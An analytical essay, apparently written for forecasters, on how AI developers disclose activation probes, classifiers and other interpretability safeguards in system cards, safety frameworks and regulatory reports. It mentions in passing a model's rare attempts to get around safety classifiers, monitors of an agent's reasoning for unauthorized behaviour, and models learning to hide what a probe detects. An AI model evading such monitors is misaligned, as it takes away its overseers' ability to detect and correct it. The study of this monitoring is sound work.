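Anthropic has kept the name "constitutional classifiers" while changing the methods behind it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) first describes a cascade of two classifiers that, with some other improvements, cut the computing overhead by a factor of 5.4 at similar robustness. The researchers then trained linear activation probes and found that the probes work better when combined with classifiers outside the model. The name now covers systems with and without probes, so a statement that a developer runs "constitutional classifiers" doesn't establish whether it uses probes.

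Later cards also use the word "classifiers", with even less detail. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Fable 5's "cybersecurity classifiers" detect cyber work and hand it to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic mentions rare attempts by the model to get around "safety classifiers". Like xAI's "input filters", either phrase could refer to probes or to something else.

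OpenAI's blog post *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) uses the word "classifier" for two different things. OpenAI first writes that it added activation classifiers to GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse. Later in the post, it describes "a system of classifiers which check the model's reasoning and actions" for unauthorized behaviour by Astra. The second system appears to be the chain-of-thought monitoring mentioned a few paragraphs earlier, which reads text and so isn't an interpretability tool.

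### Why keyword search fails in both directions

A resolver who searches developers' documents for "probe" and "probing" to learn which developers use probes on live traffic will find passages that have nothing to do with activations. In the Gemini 3 Pro framework report, Google DeepMind uses "qualitative probing" for work by outside testers and describes open-ended questions, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, that "elicit and probe model capabilities". In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attackers in a jailbreak test "can probe the model" and adjust their strategy to its replies.

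The emotion probes in Mythos Preview are real activation probes, but they are also a false match. According to *Emotion Probes*, another page of the unofficial guide, Anthropic applied them to 450 questions about the model's own circumstances. That is a study of the model rather than a safeguard on users' traffic. The search therefore returns four irrelevant passages and misses the GPT-5.6 sentence that answers the question.

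A search for "classifier" would find that sentence, along with Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Opus 5's safety classifiers and Astra's monitors. It would miss Google's "query filters" and the safeguards in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, which lists measures by function, such as "monitoring and analysis" and account moderation, and names no interpretability tool. "Activation" is probably the best single search term, since it finds both OpenAI's classifiers and Anthropic's oracles. But no keyword will work on a document that uses a general word instead, so although searching is a decent way to find relevant passages, an empty result is weak grounds for resolving a forecast "no".

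| Date | Document | Wording | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Anthropic researchers' paper on cheaper classifiers | "representation re-use" | Probes on the model's activations, in research |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card | "white-box", "probing" | SAE features, steering and output scores, in tests before release |
| November 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro framework report | "qualitative probing" | Outside testers questioning the model |
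| January 2026 | *Constitutional Classifiers++* | "linear activation probes" | Probes inside a system of "classifiers" |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 system card | "interpretability methods" | Activation oracles, attribution graphs, SAE features |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind, safety framework 3.1 | "monitoring and analysis" | Not specified |
| 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 system card | "activation classifiers" | A live safeguard that watches the model |
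| June 2026 | Anthropic, card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "cybersecurity classifiers" | A live safeguard of unspecified type |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, *Path to Astra* | "classifiers" for "reasoning and actions" | Monitoring for unauthorized behaviour |

### Disclosures that move to another document

OpenAI described GPT-5.6's activation classifiers in the system card, in a separate preview card and later in *Path to Astra*. A resolver could still miss them by treating an August document on updated GPT-5.6 models as the card for those models. In that document's introduction, OpenAI writes that it has implemented the safeguards "detailed in the GPT-5.6 System Card", and the resolver has to follow that reference to learn what the safeguards are.

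A developer can also describe one model in another model's card. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI added an appendix about GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card, and a week later it added another about "dots", a line of always-on agents. If a question's named source is "the GPT-6 Luna system card", a resolver has to decide whether an appendix to Astra's card qualifies. OpenAI also published Astra's safety overview in two places, as the opening section of the card and as a separate post, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

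A developer can change a system card without changing its web address. According to the Astra card's change log, on September 9 OpenAI revised and renamed a section about models that reason about how they will be graded, and removed a chart from it. On September 22 it replaced Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. The publication date at the top is still September 3. OpenAI deserves credit for the log, because without it two people could quote different scores from "the Astra system card" and not know why.

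Safety frameworks change in similar ways. In November 2025, Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro for misalignment against "Instrumental Reasoning Levels 1 + 2". In version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, the company merged misalignment with the risks of automated AI research. A threshold called "Stealth and Situational Awareness" appears to have replaced the old levels. The framework's list of six changes includes the merger but not the removal of the old level names.

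*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the AI governance organisation GovAI, notes that version 3.1 was the only version of the framework published without a press release. The framework now refers to "Google" instead of "Google DeepMind", which could affect how a question that names the developer strictly is resolved. The post also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate compliance frameworks to meet legal requirements, so there is one more type of document to check.

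### How often developers leave changes unexplained

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how many changes to safety frameworks a reader could identify from the developer's account of the revision. The study excludes system cards and model cards, so its figures apply to them only by analogy.

Zhu studied twelve developers that published a framework after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, and collected the public versions of each framework. Zhu also collected the developers' accounts of each revision, such as changelogs, announcement posts and redlines (copies with every edit marked). The main analysis tracks 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers.

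Zhu's method codes each commitment separately, counting any statement that binds the developer to a practice, from "must" down to "may". A change is material if it affects the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how binding it is, what the developer discloses or what follows from a result. Under these rules, removing an item from a list that follows "including" is material, but removing one from a list that follows "such as" isn't. Google introduces its list of safeguards with "may include measures such as", so if it added interpretability probes to that list and later took them out, Zhu's method would not count the removal as material.

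For each material change, the coders considered whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. A change is announced (A) if so. It is partially announced (P) if the account names the commitment or its general class but not the direction or substance of the change. It is silent (S) if the account doesn't identify it even that loosely. M is the total, A + P + S, and there are two rates:

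strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

Google DeepMind's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 had 27 material changes, of which 14 were announced, 10 partially announced and 3 silent. The strict rate, which counts both partially announced and silent changes, is 48% (13/27). The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 11% (3/27). Across the eight pairs of versions for which the developer published an account of its revisions, Zhu counted 392 material changes, including 134 partially announced and 118 silent, for a strict rate of 64% and a lenient rate of 30%. The other four pairs are all from xAI, which published no such account.

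The strict rate depends partly on how finely the coders divide a document, because one vague line in a changelog can cover several commitments. When Zhu counted by section instead, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

In one of the study's examples, Google DeepMind listed what its post-market monitoring draws on in version 2.0 of its framework, but wrote only "post-market monitoring" in version 3.0. If a developer named probes in such a passage and later shortened it, the document would no longer mention the probes, even though the developer might still be using them.

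About 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. On the strict measure, readers could not fully identify 70% of these changes from the account, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers were therefore about equally likely to leave out either kind of change entirely, but they were vaguer about the weakenings they did mention. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent. The gap on the strict measure is less certain than it looks, because four of the eight pairs have four or fewer strengthenings.

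Zhu also found nine files that developers had replaced under the same version label or at the same address. Most of the edits were trivial, such as a corrected surname. The exception was Meta's version 1.1 file, which Meta replaced in March 2025 with two material changes. Meta deleted words from the scope statement, so that the framework no longer covered models that merely match the most advanced ones. It also replaced "a catastrophic outcome" with "a threat scenario" as the trigger for withholding a model. Two copies of "version 1.1" could therefore contain different commitments.

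Relocated commitments were hard to follow too. Eight commitments survived only in a companion document or a non-binding section, and six of these counted as silent changes on the strict measure. For example, Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into its compliance framework, but its account of the revision doesn't connect the two. The framework has a changelog covering four versions, but outsiders can't check the changelog because Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions from the site that hosts them.

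Language models did most of the coding. A Claude model made the first pass, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45. Claude models also did the repeat runs, the blind re-coding of 249 disputed rows and a second coding of a fifty-row sample. No other person coded the data independently. The second coders' agreement with the final codes on whether a change was announced was about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

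After Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, the strict rate fell slightly, from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% because many changes moved from "silent" to "partially announced". It is fairly safe to conclude that developers don't fully explain most material changes to their frameworks, but it is much less certain how many they leave out altogether.

Neither rate applies to system cards. A new version of a framework replaces the old one, so a reader can compare them commitment by commitment, but a new system card usually describes a different model, and the developer never promised to repeat every test. If SAE features appear in one card and not in the next, the developer may have stopped using them, stopped reporting them or started calling them something else. Developers occasionally explain such changes. In a footnote to the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind says it retired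 some cybersecurity tests from earlier cards because they added little information. Edits to a single card, such as Astra's, are most like framework revisions, but even then a reader would need the old and new versions to check that the log is complete.

### A 2025 criterion and a 2026 release

Imagine that a forecaster wrote this in late 2025:

> Resolves yes if OpenAI's system card for a model released in 2026 states that OpenAI uses linear probes to monitor users' traffic.

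This wording was sensible at the time, because linear probes were the standard example in the research. GPT-5.6 meets most of its conditions. OpenAI released the model in 2026, the disclosure is in the system card, and a safeguard that can stop answers during generation is clearly monitoring live use. But "activation classifiers" need not be linear, and could just as well be attention probes or something like the design that Google DeepMind's researchers selected. The security company NeuralTrust summarises the card as describing classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations, but this second-hand summary doesn't settle whether they are linear either.

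A strict resolver would have to answer "no", although the forecaster presumably cared whether OpenAI monitored activations, not about the shape of the classifier. If OpenAI had disclosed the classifiers only in *Path to Astra*, even a lenient resolver would have to answer "no", because a blog post isn't a system card.

The forecaster could instead describe what the tool does:

> This question resolves yes if OpenAI has stated, in any document it published, that an automated safeguard reads the internal activations of a model released in 2026 while people use the model, and can flag, block or stop its answers. The safeguard's name does not matter.

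The question now resolves "yes" for GPT-5.6. If it named Google as the developer, it would also resolve "yes" based on Google's statement about probes in user-facing Gemini, provided the release date fits. The emotion probes don't count, because Anthropic used them to study the model. Astra's monitors of reasoning and actions don't count either, unless OpenAI discloses that they read activations. A version of the question limited to Astra would still be hard to resolve, because OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* that it built on the improvements it made for GPT-5.6, which suggests but doesn't state that the activation classifiers are still there.

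One can check whether the new wording is too loose by looking for cases that satisfy it but shouldn't. Most text filters are neural networks with activations of their own, so almost any of them would satisfy a criterion that required only that a safeguard "reads internal activations". The new wording avoids this by requiring that the safeguard read the activations of the model that users are talking to.

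Refusal training is a harder case because a model refuses requests through its own activations, and someone could argue that the trained refusal is an "automated safeguard". The criterion should require a component separate from the model's ordinary process of writing an answer, and it should exclude tools that use only the scores for possible next tokens, such as logit diff amplification.

An activation verbaliser running on live traffic would satisfy the new criterion, although it is a whole language model rather than a small classifier. That is fine if the question is about interpretability in general. If it is about probes, the criterion should also require, for example, a trained classifier that outputs a score or a label. With or without that condition, the functional version covers more cases than the 2025 original, so a forecaster who gave the original 30% should give this one a higher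 probability. For the same reason, a live question that adopts the new wording should not keep the old forecasts.

No question wording can determine whether a safeguard counts as interpretability if the developer doesn't state what the safeguard takes as input, as with the "safety classifiers" in the Opus 5 card.

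## Why do developers disclose some uses and not others?

The Claude Opus 5 system card doesn't say whether the model's "safety classifiers" read text or activations. A forecaster might infer that they don't read activations, because monitoring activations makes a developer look careful and technically strong, and Anthropic could have mentioned it in one sentence. Economists have a formal version of this reasoning, and it is the best argument for resolving a question "no" when a developer has published nothing.

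### The unravelling argument

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument, usually called "unraveling", in 1981. It applies to anyone who knows something an audience would like to know, such as a seller who knows how good a product is. *Silence is Safest* (2018), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post on company disclosure, explains the argument.

Five hypothetical developers have safeguards that outsiders would rate 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0 if they knew the details. Each developer can publish the details or stay silent, but it can't lie.

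1. If nobody publishes, outsiders can only assume the average, 50, for everyone.
2. The developer with 100 publishes, because 100 is better than 50. The average of the silent developers falls to 37.5.
3. The developers with 75 and 50 now do better by publishing too. The remaining two average 12.5.
4. The developer with 25 publishes. Only the developer with 0 is still silent, and outsiders rate it correctly.

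A developer either uses probes or doesn't, so the process takes only one step. Every developer that uses them says so, and outsiders conclude that the others don't use them.

The argument is somewhat persuasive for the question about Meta's probes. Google and OpenAI have both disclosed that they monitor activations on released models, so outsiders may come to expect such monitoring from any large developer. If Meta had probes, it would have a good reason to mention them, so not having done so by the end of 2028 would be evidence for "no".

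But the argument works only if disclosure does the developer no harm and makes it look good, the audience believes it, and the audience knows that the developer has something it could disclose. Belief is probably the easiest condition to meet. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, prohibits developers of the largest models from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so a developer that claimed to use a probe that didn't exist would be taking a legal risk. The other conditions are much less likely to hold.

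### How costs and doubt stop the unravelling

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 what happens when disclosure has a cost, for instance because competitors learn from it. Suppose that developers' ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that publishing costs 10 points. There is then a threshold, t, above which developers publish and below which they don't. A developer exactly at the threshold gets t − 10 if it publishes. If it stays silent, it gets the average rating of everyone below the threshold, which is t/2. At the threshold the two are equal:

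t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20

A developer rated 15 has a real safeguard, but publishing would deduct 10 points and leave it with 5, whereas it gets 10 by staying silent. In general, developers stay silent if their rating is below twice the deduction. If the deduction is 30, every developer rated below 60 stays silent, and if it is 50 or more, nobody gains by publishing. Silence still lowers outsiders' estimate in this model, but not to zero: with a deduction of 10, the estimate falls from 50 to 10.

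In 1985, Ronald Dye showed that the argument can also fail when disclosure is free, if the audience is unsure whether there is anything to disclose. Suppose one developer in four has nothing it could publish, perhaps because it never measured how well its safeguard works, and outsiders can't tell which developers these are. The threshold is now about 33. Developers that could publish but have a rating below 33 make up a quarter of all developers and average about 17. Those with nothing to publish make up another quarter and average 50. Together the silent developers average about 33, so a developer rated 20 can look better than it is by staying silent.

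The paper *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes this as a second layer of uncertainty, about the speaker's knowledge as well as the facts, and concludes that unravelling no longer happens when it is present. A version of this uncertainty also arises within large companies, where the people who write a system card may not know what the abuse-monitoring team is running, even though the company has that information.

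A developer may not disclose a practice, such as using probes, if publishing has drawbacks and outsiders already think the developer probably does it. Suppose that a reputation for using probes is worth 10 points and the drawbacks of publishing amount to 4. If outsiders think a silent developer has a 20% chance of using probes, silence brings 2 points and publishing adds 8, which outweighs the drawbacks. If they think the chance is 70%, silence brings 7 points and publishing adds only 3, so a developer with probes stays silent.

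If 70% of developers use probes and none of them disclose it, no single developer has a reason to start disclosing it. If all of them disclosed it, outsiders would assume that a developer who said nothing didn't use probes, so each would have a reason to continue. Either habit can last, even with the same tools and the same costs. Silence about a tool that most developers use can therefore be weaker evidence of non-use than silence about a rare one, even though we might expect a common tool to be mentioned more often.

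### Motives for publishing and for silence

Reputation is probably the strongest reason to publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) cites research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relationship with regulators. Researchers also want credit for their work. The engineers Kramár and colleagues thanked for putting probes into Gemini would have had no public recognition if the deployment had stayed secret.

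A developer may also publish a result because it supports a decision to release a model. Anthropic's steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, supported a favourable verdict on the model's alignment. Anthropic reported that steering sometimes made the model misbehave, but less often than it did with an earlier model that the company had already released. Published assessments may well overrepresent results that a company considers acceptable.

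Developers have at least as many reasons to stay silent. A detailed description of a live monitor can help people evade it. It can also save competitors months of work, because much of the effort in building a probe goes into finding out which designs fail. Both concerns apply much more to a probe's design than to its existence. OpenAI disclosed the activation classifiers on GPT-5.6 without publishing how to build them, and that was enough to resolve a forecast.

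A developer takes on legal risk even by disclosing only that it uses a technique. SB 53's rule against misleading statements makes developers' claims more believable, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to cut those claims. A developer that writes "we monitor activations for cyber abuse" and then switches the probe off for a month may have to defend that sentence. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, but a vaguer sentence, or none, still carries less risk.

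A developer takes on more risk by promising to use an interpretability tool than by describing how it has used one. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own safety framework and to justify any material change publicly within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues note that each violation of the framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that promised in its framework to use probes would have to keep using them or explain why it had stopped, even if it had found something better. Stelling and colleagues also found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions in their frameworks, so developers are unlikely to commit to any particular interpretability tool there.

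Another reason for silence, given in the title of the post on unravelling, is that a company may not know what its audience wants. Safety researchers would be pleased to learn that a developer reads a model's activations during every conversation, but some users might see this only as a new way for the company to watch them. When audiences disagree, disclosure doesn't clearly make the company look good, so the first step of the unravelling argument fails.

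Developers may omit uses mostly for mundane reasons. Cards are short, their writers have a release date to meet, and a probe that has worked without incident for a year isn't news. Someone who writes "query filters" instead of naming four kinds of filter may just be saving space.

### Which uses probably go unreported

Nobody outside the companies can measure how often each level of use is disclosed, so any ranking of the four levels is inferred from these motives. Research that never affects a product should be fairly well reported, because it is usually done to be published. Failed experiments are an exception, but few forecasts depend on them.

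Developers are probably next most likely to disclose uses in release assessment, because they already have to write about their tests at release, and an examination of the model's internals makes a good addition to the card. But they are more likely to report the first use of a method than the tenth. If white-box audits become routine, developers may give them only a line in some cards or leave them out, and a reader could mistake that for a decline in use.

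Live monitoring is likely to be underreported. The concerns about evasion and competitors apply most directly to it, and it can start at any time, so a probe deployed four months after a model's release would miss that model's system card. Google and OpenAI have each disclosed live monitoring, which shows that developers are sometimes willing to do so. But a list compiled from publications includes only the cases developers chose to publish, so these two disclosures can't show how many others there were.

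Intervention in training is probably the use least likely to appear in these documents. Training methods are among developers' most closely guarded secrets. Training a model against a probe is also controversial, because the model may learn to hide what the probe detects instead of changing its behaviour, so a developer that disclosed it would invite criticism. The documents discussed earlier contain no clear case of intervention, which is consistent both with developers doing it without disclosing it and with hardly anyone doing it.

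The same motives affect whether developers say a use is required or one-off. A developer that writes "we require steering before every release" makes a promise about future models, which it avoids by writing only "we used steering on this model." Developers may therefore underreport required uses compared with one-off uses, at least in the binding parts of a framework.

### What the law requires

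These motives could matter less if the law required developers to name their methods publicly. As of late 2026, none of the three main sets of rules requires this.

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building*. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Before or when such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how outside evaluators were involved and any other steps the developer took to fulfil its framework. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

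The California law doesn't require the summaries to name methods. A developer could write that it had assessed the risk of loss of control and found it acceptable, without mentioning steering or probes. Developers must also report the steps they took to fulfil their framework, which could include using a probe, but mainly if the framework called for one. The law also defines "catastrophic" narrowly, as roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A probe that looks for ordinary fraud would fall outside that definition.

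Developers may redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it as far as these concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But a developer seldom needs to redact a summary, because it can leave a probe out when it writes the text. A resolver then has no redaction note, which would at least have shown that a safeguard existed.

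Probes added after a model's release are another gap in disclosure. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified version" of a model, and developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide what is substantial. A probe doesn't change the model, so a developer could reasonably decide that adding one doesn't require a new report.

SB 53 addresses late model cards, which were a problem in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public that March as an experimental version and published the first model card about three weeks later. Someone resolving a forecast with a March 31 deadline would have had no card to consult. The law would now require a report by the time of release if the model was above the computing threshold. However, its definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to outsiders primarily so that they can develop or evaluate it. A company could argue that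 this exclusion covers an experimental release, but the argument would be weak for a model that anyone can use.

The European Union's Code of Practice calls for much more detail, but most of it goes to the regulator. The Code is optional, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The Act's relevant duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later.

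Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers that sign the Code must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. The report must describe "all safety mitigations implemented", how they meet the Code's requirements and their limitations. It must also explain how the developer conducted its evaluations. The Code's examples of suitable methods include red-teaming and filtering inputs or outputs, but none refers to probes or activations. Even so, the requirement to describe all mitigations seems to cover a probe that screens users' requests. Developers must send the report unredacted unless national security laws require redactions.

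The public is entitled to much less. Signatories have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate the risks, and the summary needs only high-level descriptions of the safeguards. They may remove anything that would undermine a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. A developer can publish its full report and give the AI Office the public link, but the Code doesn't require full publication.

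Even the AI Office might not learn promptly about a probe added after release. Signatories must update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have stayed the same. Adding a probe may not change any of these. Signatories must still keep a detailed, current description of their safeguards, which the AI Office can request.

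The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's rules on transparency reports and redactions almost word for word. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Unlike California's law, it requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles matters such as mitigations. This might produce more specific frameworks, although it doesn't oblige anyone to name a tool. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and breaking one's own framework counts as a violation. The threat of a larger fine may well make developers less willing to promise anything specific.

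| Rules | Must the developer name its methods? | Who sees the report? | What may the developer leave out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | No, summaries are enough | The public | Trade secrets and security matters, with a note on each redaction where possible |
| EU Code of Practice (optional, in force) | No list of methods, but the report must describe all safety mitigations and how evaluations worked | The AI Office in full; the public may get a summary | Almost nothing for the AI Office; sensitive commercial and security details for the public |
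| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No, summaries are enough | The public | Same grounds as in California |

Both state laws also require large developers to send a state office a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. The public has no right to see these summaries. If a developer uses probes mainly to monitor its own AI agents, any official account of that use is likely to be in them.

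### How much developers differ

Because the law leaves so much to developers' discretion, a company's disclosure habits matter more than its legal duties. Two scoring projects give some idea of how these habits differ between companies, though neither measures how often developers disclose interpretability work.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria, such as whether the company commits to external audits. On transparency about evaluation results, scores ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest because its framework committed it to sharing summaries with the public, government, its staff, its board and the trust that oversees the company. OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%. Google DeepMind scored 43% because it only aimed to inform the authorities if a model reached a critical level and posed a material risk to public safety. All twelve scored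 zero on one part of this criterion, a commitment to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

These scores measure written promises, and practice can be better or worse. Google DeepMind hadn't committed to publishing its evaluation results, yet its framework report on Gemini 3 Pro includes some. It has also revised its framework since the study came out, so the 43% describes an older version. Anthropic's 77% is not the probability that it would disclose a live probe.

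The scores for safeguards are more relevant to interpretability. Companies scored lowest on what the study calls assurance processes, which are meant to keep a model under control even if the model is untrustworthy. Interpretability would naturally be part of these processes. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, and nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Companies typically described open research directions instead of measures they would take. A resolver will therefore probably find little about interpretability in the frameworks, even if the developers' safety teams use it every week.

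The second project has a much wider scope. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies that develop large general-purpose models. It covered 13 companies and used 100 indicators, according to the project's website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025). The average score was 40 out of 100, with IBM first and xAI and Midjourney last, according to the news site aicatnews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

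FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026) compares the 2025 average score of 40 with an earlier average of 58 and concludes that leading companies are increasingly concealing information. That may be partly true, but the two averages aren't directly comparable. For 2025, the team that produces the scores changed the indicators, made several of them harder to satisfy, and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. A company that disclosed the same information both times could have scored lower the second time.

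The team has also changed how it collects information. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that the researchers searched for public information themselves for the first edition, in October 2023, and that the average score was 37. For the latest edition, seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on their own models, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The team had to prepare the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic, which made the strongest written commitments to transparency in the other study, didn't submit its own report for this one. Meta did, which suggests that it will sometimes provide information on request that it hasn't published on its own initiative.

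The index also covers subjects that have little to do with safeguards. One indicator in the first edition was whether a company disclosed the wages it paid for data labour. A company's score on indicators like that doesn't show how much it discloses about its monitors or probes. The models in the latest edition include Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4, which all predate the first disclosures of live activation monitoring, so the scores can't show how these companies have reported on it since.

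## How much does a published statement of use prove?

Suppose Meta writes in a 2028 system card that it "used activation probes to study cyber misuse" in its latest model. This wouldn't prove that Meta monitored users' traffic on a released model. It may have run the probes for a week, on stored conversations, with a version of the model it never released. In that case, it would be wrong to resolve a question about such monitoring as "yes".

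Developers probably don't often invent a safeguard outright, given the legal risk. A forecast is more likely to be wrongly resolved as yes because a reader overinterprets a true statement.

### Four gaps between a statement and adoption

A reader may mistake an experiment that a developer describes for a routine practice. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic writes of its steering tests, "We tuned steering strengths ad hoc". Weak steering had little effect and strong steering made the model's answers incoherent, so the team looked for the largest visible effect short of that point. It needed a lower strength for the long audits than for the honeypots, and it left out transcripts that a classifier had marked as garbled. This is normal for a first experiment, but a routine check would need settings that stay the same from one model to the next, and Anthropic writes that it still wants more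 systematic methods. The passage supports a claim of one-off use in release assessment.

The second gap is between the model that users get and an earlier checkpoint, a version saved partway through training. Anthropic trained its sparse autoencoder on "a model snapshot during post-training". It then checked that the autoencoder rebuilt the activations of other snapshots about as accurately, with about as few active features, and applied it to the final model. That is enough evidence of use in the release assessment of Sonnet 4.5 itself. The experiment that used the autoencoder's features to predict misaligned answers is weaker evidence, because the team ran it only on an earlier snapshot. Anthropic states in the card that results come from the deployed model unless it specifies otherwise, so a resolver has to look for exceptions. One is the capabilities assessment, which includes scores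 from every snapshot tested. Including them all is a cautious way to judge danger, but it means that a score in a card can describe a version nobody outside the company used.

Developers also often write that a test "informed" a decision, which is a much weaker claim than that it changed one. Anthropic deployed Sonnet 4.5 under its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards "informed by the testing described here". But it had already prepared for those safeguards because it expected the model to be at least about as capable as Claude Opus 4.1, and it would probably have chosen the same level without the interpretability work. The statement is evidence that interpretability was used in the release assessment, but not that the model had to pass an interpretability check.

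Finally, a published statement of use may apply to only one domain or product, not all of a model's traffic. Google's probes in "user-facing instances of Gemini" target cyber misuse, and OpenAI's activation classifiers on GPT-5.6 cover sensitive domains. Both statements are evidence of live monitoring, but only of some subjects and perhaps only in some products. If a chat app carries 40% of a model's traffic, and a probe runs only on the 10% of the app's conversations that an earlier filter selects, the probe covers 4% of the model's traffic. The developer can still truthfully write that it monitors the model with probes.

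These doubts compound when a question asks about settled adoption. A reader who is 80% confident on each of the four points, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41% confident that all four hold (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The points are probably linked, since a developer that runs a probe routinely is more likely to run it widely, so the right figure is somewhat higher. A question that asks only whether a developer ever monitored any released model with a probe avoids most of these doubts.

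### Results that never reach the page

A card that reports three successful analyses could come from a team that tried three or thirty. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a position paper, accepts that developers have reasons to present their systems favourably and disclose selectively. It also discusses "safetywashing", in which an organisation appears safer by publishing information or meeting formal metrics without improving safety much. The paper proposes making a developer's model card consistent with its usage policy and licence, so that selective disclosure is harder to sustain. That may work for claims about permitted uses, but it wouldn't help much with interpretability, because developers have no reason to mention a failed steering experiment in a licence or usage policy.

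Some null results do get published. Anthropic reports in the Sonnet 4.5 card that comparing early and final snapshots turned up no features related to deception or secrecy, and it warns that these experiments are "far from airtight". But finding no deception is good news for the company, so this example is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would have published a different kind of null result, such as its researchers studying a model's features for a month and learning nothing useful about its safety.

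When developers don't report failures, a forecast can wrongly resolve yes. Suppose a developer describes a probe in a 2026 system card, finds in 2027 that it raises too many false alarms, and stops using it without publishing the change. In 2028, someone resolving the forecast may find the 2026 card still online and take it as a description of current practice.

If the next card omits the section on the probe, the developer may have stopped using the probe or may have cut the section to save space. A note that the developer has retired the method would suggest the first explanation, and a link to a separate paper would suggest the second. Without either, the earlier card proves only that the developer used the probe at the time the card describes.

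It would help to know how many evaluations developers run but never report. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring this in *Evaluation Cards*, but they measure only how much information is missing from published results. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, interviewed 12 practitioners and listed what a good report should contain. They then combined existing databases into one collection of 101,955 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and used software to check which of those items were present.

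For each combination of model, benchmark and metric, the study's software looked for the minimum settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answer. At least one was missing in 96.5% of cases. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries contained none. For 98.2% of all pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. For one Llama 3.2 entry on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, one organisation reported a score of 20.9% and another reported 61.8%.

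None of this counts evaluations that were never published. The closest measure is a field for preregistration, a public plan that researchers file before running a test so that readers can later see whether a planned test went unreported. That field was empty for every benchmark. Some of the gaps may come from the data collection rather than the developers, since Reuel and colleagues took much of the data from leaderboards and community contributions and don't claim that it is complete. The study also covers benchmark scores, not interpretability, where outsiders probably have a harder time checking claims. Anyone with a paid account can rerun a benchmark on a closed model, but only the developer can give access to its activations.

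### When developers published bad news

Developers do publish some unfavourable findings. Anthropic published its steering results for Sonnet 4.5 even though they suggested that its tests may underrate the model's risk, and the paper on Gemini's probes includes the attacks that the probes missed.

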